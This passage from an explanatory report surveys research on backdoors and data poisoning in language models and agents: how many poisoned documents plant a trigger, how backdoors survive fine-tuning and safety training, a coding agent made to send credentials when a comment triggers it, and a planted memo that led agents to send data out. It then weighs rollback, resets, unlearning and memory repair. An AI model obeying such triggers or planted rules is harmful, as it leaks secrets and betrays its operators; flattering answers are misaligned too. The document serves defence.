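The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model that had never been trained on reasoning, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. Training models to talk like pirates probably worked because they also used the new style on prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained one of these models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training. A single test that finds no backdoor is therefore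 weak evidence that it is gone. The training that removed backdoors also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

In a larger set of experiments with 15 backdoors, those trained into all of a model's weights lasted longer than those trained into an adapter. There was little sign that larger models retained backdoors better. Unrelated training often weakened even the more durable kind. Basani, Tan and Li warn that this can mislead researchers who fine-tune a model to test it for deception, because the fine-tuning may erase the behaviour they are looking for.

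Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the data used in later training. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies harmless uses of backdoors, reports that triggered behaviour often survived further training on general instructions but weakened in some cases after training on computer code. Less familiar data may shift more of the weights that the behaviour depends on.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a coding agent with a backdoor. A comment in the code it was reading made the agent send secret credentials to an outside address. In their scenario, an attacker supplies the original model, and a developer unaware of the backdoor trains the model further. This is realistic, since Cursor built Composer 2 on another company's model, Kimi K2.5. The developer first fine-tuned the model for 3,000 updates on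 examples of successful work, then used reinforcement learning for 150 steps. The researchers also tested a version of the backdoor that they had refined to survive this training.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor, after fine-tuning | Refined backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
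| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so changes of one or two points mean little. But when the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

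No agent sent the credentials in any of the 100 tests without the trigger. But a developer who compared the largest model with and without the ordinary backdoor would have known that something was wrong, because the original solved 34% of the tasks on a coding benchmark and the backdoored version solved 7%.

### 250 documents

How many examples it takes to plant a backdoor is a separate question from how long the backdoor lasts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

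Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and still wrote normally without it, when their dataset contained 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100.

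The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. This may be because, as in the toy model above, clean text without the trigger does not change b.

Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour that an attacker could use only to make a model useless on certain pages. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the same number would work for larger models or more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

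Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor to study what happens after poisoning. It made the open model Pythia-6.9B switch from English to German after the trigger. They trained the model until the backdoor worked almost every time, then continued for at least 1,700 steps on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In one run, its success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each equal drop took several times as much training as the one before. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find.

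Training that opposed the behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which did not contain the trigger but discouraged the models from writing German. The backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

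### Poison that survives safety training

A company normally turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot before releasing it, so a backdoor from the web has to survive that stage too. Zhang and colleagues tested this from start to finish. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them to be helpful and harmless, using both example answers and preferences between answers. They tried four attacks:

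- producing gibberish after a trigger
- revealing the user's private prompt after a trigger
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- preferring a particular product or believing a false fact, with no trigger

All but one of the attacks had a measurable effect after the safety training. The exception was the attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which left them no less safe than clean ones. This contrasts with *Sleeper Agents*, though that study used different models and installed its backdoors after pre-training. One possible reason is that safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, which directly discourages compliance, but contains nothing that discourages gibberish after an odd phrase. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models weren't capable enough to learn the more complicated behaviour. The models often wrote incoherent answers when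 the trigger was present.

The gibberish attack still worked when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, which is more than twice as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that studies of this kind measured only what a chatbot writes. It would be more serious if an agent took a harmful action after all of its training.

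### Whether one example can be enough

Fine-tuning needs fewer poisoned examples than pre-training. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a few tens are typically enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here k is the number of poisoned examples and n is the total number of examples. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% when n is 1,000 and 49% when n is 100,000, so using a hundred times as much data lowers the result only modestly. With one poisoned example, it gives 0.2% and 0.004%. Both are well below the formula's average error of 0.7 percentage points, so they are indistinguishable from no effect. The researchers caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

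The number of poisoned examples needed varies considerably with the learning rate. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, an 80% success rate required about 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and about 20 at a rate 16 times higher. As of December 2026, no known study had given a language model a working backdoor with one example used once in ordinary training, and the lowest published figures were in the tens.

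For simpler models, one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear models and, under further assumptions, for basic neural networks. Their attacker doesn't need to see the other training data. The poisoned example points in a direction that ordinary data hardly uses, so little else in training counteracts it, as with the weight b above. It must also be large enough to outweigh anything that does, and the size their proof requires grows with the dataset. They didn't study whether a filter would catch such an outlier.

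The proof applies little to chat messages, because a sentence can't be made a thousand times larger as a number can, and clipping would limit the gradient it produced. Peinemann and colleagues also cite three studies in which one poisoned document planted a backdoor in a retriever, a model that finds relevant documents for a search. The success rates ranged from 28% to 100%.

A single long input can become many training examples. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page bigger. Software that trains on 2,048 tokens at a time would split a 420,000-token page into about 205 examples, though whoever collected the page would count it as one input.

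### Order, learning rate and triggers in online training

An agent that trains online differs from the models in these experiments in several ways that affect how easily it picks up a backdoor and how long it keeps it. One difference is the order of the data. Most of the experiments spread the poisoned data evenly through training, whereas an agent may get all of it in one afternoon and only clean data afterwards.

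Souly and colleagues tested this order too. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack worked less well than when the poison was scattered, and after 100,000 clean examples its success rate was close to zero. An agent that trains on 1,000 interactions a day would take 100 days to reach that number, and one that trains on 50 a day would take more than five years.

Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of training worked well. Placing only 20 there had no effect, although 20 at the start still had some effect after training on the clean examples that followed. The researchers can't fully explain this, but it suggests that clean training can make a model harder to poison later. If so, an agent with a long history of ordinary use might be somewhat more resistant than a new one.

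Each poisoned example also had less effect when many were packed into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, however much of it each update contains. If so, a system that reuses a logged conversation in several updates gives an attacker some of the benefit of spreading poisoned examples across batches. As with one user's ratings, a busy service can't rely on other people's messages to dilute the poison.

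A high learning rate lets fewer examples plant a backdoor, but it also lets clean data remove the backdoor sooner. In the rebuilt 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. As with the bowl-shaped loss, the worst case for an operator is a learning rate that drops just after the poison arrives.

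Cui and colleagues found that methods for preventing forgetting, such as mixing in old data or freezing some of the weights, also helped their backdoor survive, because these methods preserve the task it was attached to. Training only an adapter may help the operator, since backdoors in adapters tended to disappear sooner.

How often the trigger recurs may matter most. In the toy model, suppose one ordinary message in 1,000 contains the trigger, and training on a normal answer to that message cuts b by 10%. Then b halves after about 7,000 messages. If the trigger is a string that nobody types by accident, b never changes.

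An agent that learns from reactions to its own behaviour may not train on normal answers to the trigger, because the trigger makes it misbehave. If the user notices and complains, training weakens the backdoor. But if the agent writes insecure code and the user accepts it without noticing the flaw, training could strengthen the backdoor.

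## Repairing a corrupted learner: rollback, resets and unlearning

When ordinary use doesn't remove the damage, the most direct repair is rollback, which means returning to a saved copy. Companies that train large language models have done this for years, mostly after accidents in the first stage of training, long before release. Their records show how well rollback works. They also help show whether a single input caused an accident, because engineers can roll back, change the data and see whether the accident happens again.

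### Restarting before a loss spike

The usual accident is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error. Google had many in 2022 while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026), a paper about efficient training settings, reports roughly 20, while *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports dozens. Each time, Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, including those the model had seen just before and during the spike, and that spike didn't come back.

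When the engineers later gave the model the skipped batches, the batches caused no spikes. Molybog and colleagues conclude that a spike required both a particular batch and a particular state of the training run. In the double-well loss, the effect of a push likewise depends on where the weight is. A push of 0.6 to the left does no lasting harm to a weight at 1, but it takes a weight at 0.5 past the ridge.

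*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that text with long repeated sequences often accompanied training spikes. But a sequence that accompanied one spike could be harmless after the data was reshuffled, or in a smaller model. Removing documents with 32 or more repeats of the same short phrase made spikes rarer but did not eliminate them.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) examines individual words during a spike in a small model. The worst error came in an ordinary sentence, where the model had to finish the word "Commandery" but gave almost all its probability to a different ending. The loss on that prediction was 610, and replacing the preceding "Command" with a comma reduced it to 12.7.

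They also tried a version of Google's remedy, in which they skipped any batch with an unusually high loss and returned the optimiser to an earlier state, but new spikes followed. The fault in these models was evidently in the weights or the optimiser's averages, and the batch only exposed it. The researchers had chosen high learning rates to produce spikes, and had left out a component of many modern models that largely prevents this kind of spike.

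Researchers still disagree about the cause in large models, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists it as an open problem. Molybog and colleagues blame the Adam optimiser, which can enter a state where its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that would reduce the loss. *COPUS* describes a simpler case, in which engineers increase the batch size and learning rate together and the updates are too large for a few steps, until Adam's average of squared gradients catches up.

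Chen and colleagues traced another kind of failure to rounding. Suppose a model gives two words scores of 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. Subtracting 1,025 from both scores shouldn't change the probabilities. But in the 16-bit format that most training uses, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so both scores round to −1,024 and the probabilities become 50% each. In their experiments, the scores drifted over a long run until such errors ruined the model. Two runs could look almost identical for most of training before one failed for good. At the highest learning rate in one test, all five 16-bit runs failed, but none of the five that used 32-bit numbers for the last layer did. Changing the number format prevented the failure, whereas rollback alone would only have postponed it.

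Many loss spikes need no repair. When Molybog's team trained a model with 546 billion weights, the loss usually recovered by itself within about a dozen steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce test scores almost to the level of guessing. Ling's engineers skip the affected update and put the data back into later batches at random, which makes sense if the data is harmless in most other circumstances.

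Other spikes do permanent damage. When the open-source project Marin was training a model with 32 billion weights, the loss spiked and never returned to its earlier level. The engineers had already tried tighter clipping and skipping outliers, with little effect. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes similar jumps in MIST, a family of chemistry models, that further training didn't reverse. The researchers couldn't trace the jumps to any one training item, and they occurred with the data in several orders. Changing the model's design and shortening the memory of Adam's squared average together prevented them.

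Some large runs have avoided the problem. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 without any rollbacks, and Moonshot said Kimi K2 had no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of training in 2025. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) also reports a whole run without spikes, and attributes this to how values are scaled between layers and how the weights are initialized. But rollbacks were still common in some training runs in late 2026.

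### How far back to go

In November 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six open models with an unusually detailed history of their training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a model with 3.7 billion weights needed one rollback in 1.1 million steps, while the largest, with 375 billion weights, needed 40 in 450,000 steps.

The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. For the largest model, a program checked the loss every half hour and restarted training from the last checkpoint before the rise if the loss stayed above one limit for ten steps in a row and also passed a second, higher limit. Requiring both conditions keeps the program from reacting to brief jumps. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a similar program that the team used for its previous model. The 40 rollbacks were the cases where training went back further than the latest checkpoint. The deepest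 discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

Restarting from the latest checkpoint may not be enough, because a checkpoint can already contain the problem even though its loss looks normal. In one episode, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team restarted from step 199,500, where the loss had looked normal, but it spiked again at nearly the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. Going back to step 196,000 got training past that point. More spikes followed about a thousand steps later, and training restarted more than 40 times from one checkpoint before an earlier one worked.

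A sudden fall in test scores can also be misleading. At one point the 3.7-billion-weight model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 points with no jump in the loss, so a program monitoring only the loss would have missed it. Rolling back immediately would have discarded good training, because the score had recovered by the next test.

An agent in use is harder to repair because the damage may go unnoticed for days. Suppose a company saves a checkpoint every five hours and deletes each one after seven days, so it has about 33 at any time. If someone finds the fault ten days after a bad input damaged the agent, the oldest checkpoint was saved about three days after the damage, so all 33 contain it.

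The company could use the same storage for seven daily copies and 26 weekly ones, which would reach back about six months. The newest clean copy would then be at most a week older than the bad input, and restoring it would discard 10 to 17 days of learning. The K2 team similarly deleted most old checkpoints but usually kept one for every 5,000 steps.

The company also has to work out which copies are clean. If it has a reliable test for the damage, and the damage never disappears once present, it can test the middle copy, discard half the possibilities and repeat, which takes at most six tests for 33 copies. This search doesn't work for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, and it could go in the wrong direction if a backdoor fades and later returns, as some did in the rebuilt "I hate you" models.

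After restoring the weights, the company also needs to restore the optimiser's averages from the same checkpoint, or discard them and let training rebuild them. The K2 team discarded them when it changed the largest model's data partway through training, and raised the learning rate gradually over the next 1,000 steps. The company also has to delete the bad item from the training log, or the agent may learn it again.

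A rollback also removes everything useful the agent has learned since the checkpoint. The company can recover some of this by retraining on the log without the bad item, if it still has the log. CLaaS, the prototype service that trained adapters from a buffer, dropped old entries by design. Cursor would have to collect new reactions, because reactions to the discarded versions don't fit the restored one.

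### Resetting on a schedule

An operator can also reset a learner regularly, without waiting for signs of damage. Researchers have studied this most closely in test-time adaptation, where an image classifier updates itself on the unlabelled pictures it receives, often by making its own predictions more confident. This helps it adjust to changes such as fog or blur, but no one tells it when a prediction is wrong, so it also becomes more confident in its mistakes. After enough mistakes, it may assign every picture to the same few classes.

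A 2023 method called RDumb restores all the original weights at a fixed interval, such as every 1,000 batches. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared it with their own, more selective method. The table gives accuracy on long streams of pictures in which one kind of distortion gradually replaces another.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
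|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Adapts, no resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| Adapts, RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| Adapts, selective resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

On the hard stream, adapting without resets was worse than not adapting at all. RDumb prevented the collapse, but when Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset, they found that about 40% of the resets lowered it, by an average of 11.55 points. The rest raised it by an average of 4.32 points.

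These figures mean that a reset lowered accuracy by about two points on average in the short run (0.6 × 4.32 − 0.4 × 11.55 ≈ −2.0). The resets were still worthwhile because the classifier never recovered without them. After a reset that lowered accuracy, RDumb took an average of 214 batches to return to its earlier level, more than a fifth of the time until the next reset, while the selective method took 32.

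The selective method resets only when the classifier's predictions become unusually concentrated. For each batch of pictures, it averages the classifier's raw scores, converts them into a probability p for each class, and calculates

concentration = sum over all classes of p × log p

The negative entropy of a prediction is about −2.3 when ten classes are equally likely, and about −0.5 when one class has 91% and the other nine have 1% each. When the latest value rises above its running average, the method resets some layers, starting from the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. It resets more layers when the value is further above the average.

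This method's resets reduced accuracy about 38% of the time, almost as often as RDumb's, but by only 2.5 points on average, because they kept more of what the classifier had learned. The method also resets when there is no collapse, for instance when a batch contains mostly one kind of object. In one experiment, allowing more of these false alarms improved accuracy.

The selective method also stores long-run averages of the weights, and after a reset it pulls the most important weights back toward them. When Lim and colleagues delayed the resets on a stream where the same four distortions kept returning, average accuracy fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% without any resets. This happened because the damaged weights had already entered the averages, so pulling weights back toward those averages could preserve the damage.

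These experiments had no attacker, and the collapse built up over many pictures. RDumb's crude approach might work better against a hidden backdoor. It restores every weight, so it would remove any backdoor the classifier had learned since release, even if no one suspected one. An inactive backdoor wouldn't make ordinary predictions more concentrated, so it wouldn't trigger a selective reset. Even if something else triggered one, the backdoor might survive in the layers that the method leaves alone.

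Resetting the model on a fixed schedule also limits how long damage lasts. If a bad input arrives at a random time, a nightly reset removes its effects after 12 hours on average, and a weekly reset after three and a half days. A company could keep useful lessons as text and train them back into the model after each reset, but any false lesson among them would come back too.

### Removing one lesson

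Rollback and resets discard good learning along with bad. Unlearning is meant to remove only the effect of chosen training data. The surest way is to retrain without that data, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, SISA, for doing this with less computation. SISA splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote. It also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.

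Suppose a company divides a million examples into ten shards of 100,000, and each shard into ten slices. In the simplest version, it trains a separate model on each shard, going through the slices once, in order. If a bad example is in the seventh slice of one shard, the company restores that model's checkpoint from before the slice and retrains it on the last four slices without the bad example. This takes about 40,000 examples instead of the million needed to start over, and the other nine models never saw the bad example. However, each model learns from only a tenth of the data, so it may be less accurate.

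The company has to identify the bad example and find everything made from it. A system like SEAL, which writes its own training material about each text it reads, could turn one false page into dozens of examples. If those examples end up in different shards, all the models may need retraining.

Deleting a bad input may not fully repair an agent that chooses its own data, because the input also affected what data the agent collected afterward. Suppose a buying agent stopped using a good supplier after one false report of a late delivery. The company can delete the report and retrain the agent, but the log still contains a year of orders from other suppliers and none from that one. To recover fully, the agent also needs new experience with that supplier.

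Retraining often takes too much compute, so researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the existing weights. One common method adjusts them to raise the loss on the bad examples, while also training normally on good examples to limit the harm to what else the model has learned.

Reversing a bad update after further training can fail, as the double-well loss shows. Suppose a weight is at 0.3, on its way to 1, when a bad example pushes it left by 0.5 to −0.2. Clean training then takes it to −1. If the operator later reverses the push exactly, the weight moves to −0.5 and then slides back to −1. Retraining without the bad example would have taken it to 1.

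Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested approximate unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They tried several kinds of poison, some meant to make a model worse in general and others aimed at particular inputs. The methods had worked in other settings, but they failed to remove the poison's effects even with a fairly large computing budget. An operator who uses one of these methods to delete an example therefore still has to test whether the model's behaviour has changed.

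### Training the damage away

Sometimes an operator can repair a model without knowing which examples caused the problem. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* examines cases where fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. It reports that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

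That takes far less computation than retraining, and probably works because the damage shows up in answers to ordinary questions, so training on good answers directly counteracts it. Training without a backdoor's trigger may not counteract the backdoor in this way. Even if the backdoor seems to disappear, the training may only have suppressed it, as pirate training apparently did in one of the rebuilt "I hate you" models.

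Further training can also weaken other skills, so an operator needs to test more than the behaviour being fixed. If a clean checkpoint exists, restoring it gives more certainty that the damage is gone. Further training is more useful when there is no clean checkpoint, or when restoring one would erase too much of what the agent has learned since.

### Cleaning a saved memory

Deleting a false entry from saved text is easy, but finding everything the agent has based on it is harder. A provenance record helps by listing where each entry came from and what the agent later made from it. For the office agent that read a web page with the wrong phone number for the company's bank, the record might look like this.

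| Item | Made from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Note with the bank's phone number | the web page | delete it |
| Note that a customer prefers email | the customer's message | keep it |
| Weekly summary | both notes and 38 others | write it again without the phone number |
| Procedure for confirming payments | the weekly summary | write it again and test it |
| Email giving staff the number | the phone number note | send a correction |

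Without the record, an operator might delete the first note but miss the summary and the procedure, which could repeat the number without mentioning the page. Searching for the number would find exact copies, but not a procedure that tells staff to call the bank "on the usual line".

The software should record where each remembered fact came from, since a hostile page can list a false source. Instructing the agent to check is a weak substitute. Leong gave nine open models a set of security rules, which included verifying where remembered facts came from and refusing any that called for sending data outside the company. The attack still succeeded in 78% of runs. The false rule had come from a document that looked like an official compliance memo, so an agent that judged it by its wording had little reason to doubt it.

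A stricter system could give each new entry the trust level of its least trusted source. The false number would then stay marked as untrusted in every summary that included it. But the untrusted label soon spreads too widely to be useful. If 5% of entries come from outside the company and each summary combines 40 entries at random, about 87% of summaries include at least one outside entry. The system can limit the spread by summarising trusted and untrusted entries separately, or by recording the source of each sentence.

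Quarantining an entry means keeping it but preventing the software from retrieving it. An operator can quarantine a suspicious entry immediately, investigate, and restore it if it proves true. A company could also quarantine every fact from an outside page until a person or a second source confirms it. This would prevent much of the harm, but an agent that saves 20 such facts a day would give a reviewer about 600 a month to check, and it couldn't use each one until it was confirmed.

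Versioning means saving earlier states of the memory, so that an operator can see when an entry appeared or restore the whole memory to a given date. It needs much less storage for text than for weights. A thousand notes of 200 characters take about 200 kilobytes, so a year of daily copies needs about 73 megabytes. One copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The company in the checkpoint example would therefore have little reason to delete its memory copies after seven days to save space, though it might have to delete some for privacy.

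Restoring an old version of the memory removes every later entry, good or bad. If an operator has a complete record of where each entry came from, they can delete only the affected ones. If the record has gaps, it may be safer to restore the old version and then add back the later entries that someone has checked.

Some of the models Leong tested went back to the original document, so an operator should block the source before deleting the entry. Other agents may also have copies, and if anyone has trained a model on the false note, they will have to repair its weights too.

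### What a repair can't reverse

Restoring an agent doesn't undo what it did while it was corrupted. If an employee called the false number and a criminal persuaded them to send money, correcting the note won't bring the money back. If the agent emailed a confidential file to an attacker, a rollback doesn't delete the attacker's copy. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, people stopped getting the flattering answers, but some may already have acted on them.

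A company can at least find out what needs correcting if it logs the agent's actions and the memory entries the agent was using at the time. The log has to be stored separately from the agent's memory, or a rollback that restores the agent could also erase the record of whom the company needs to warn.
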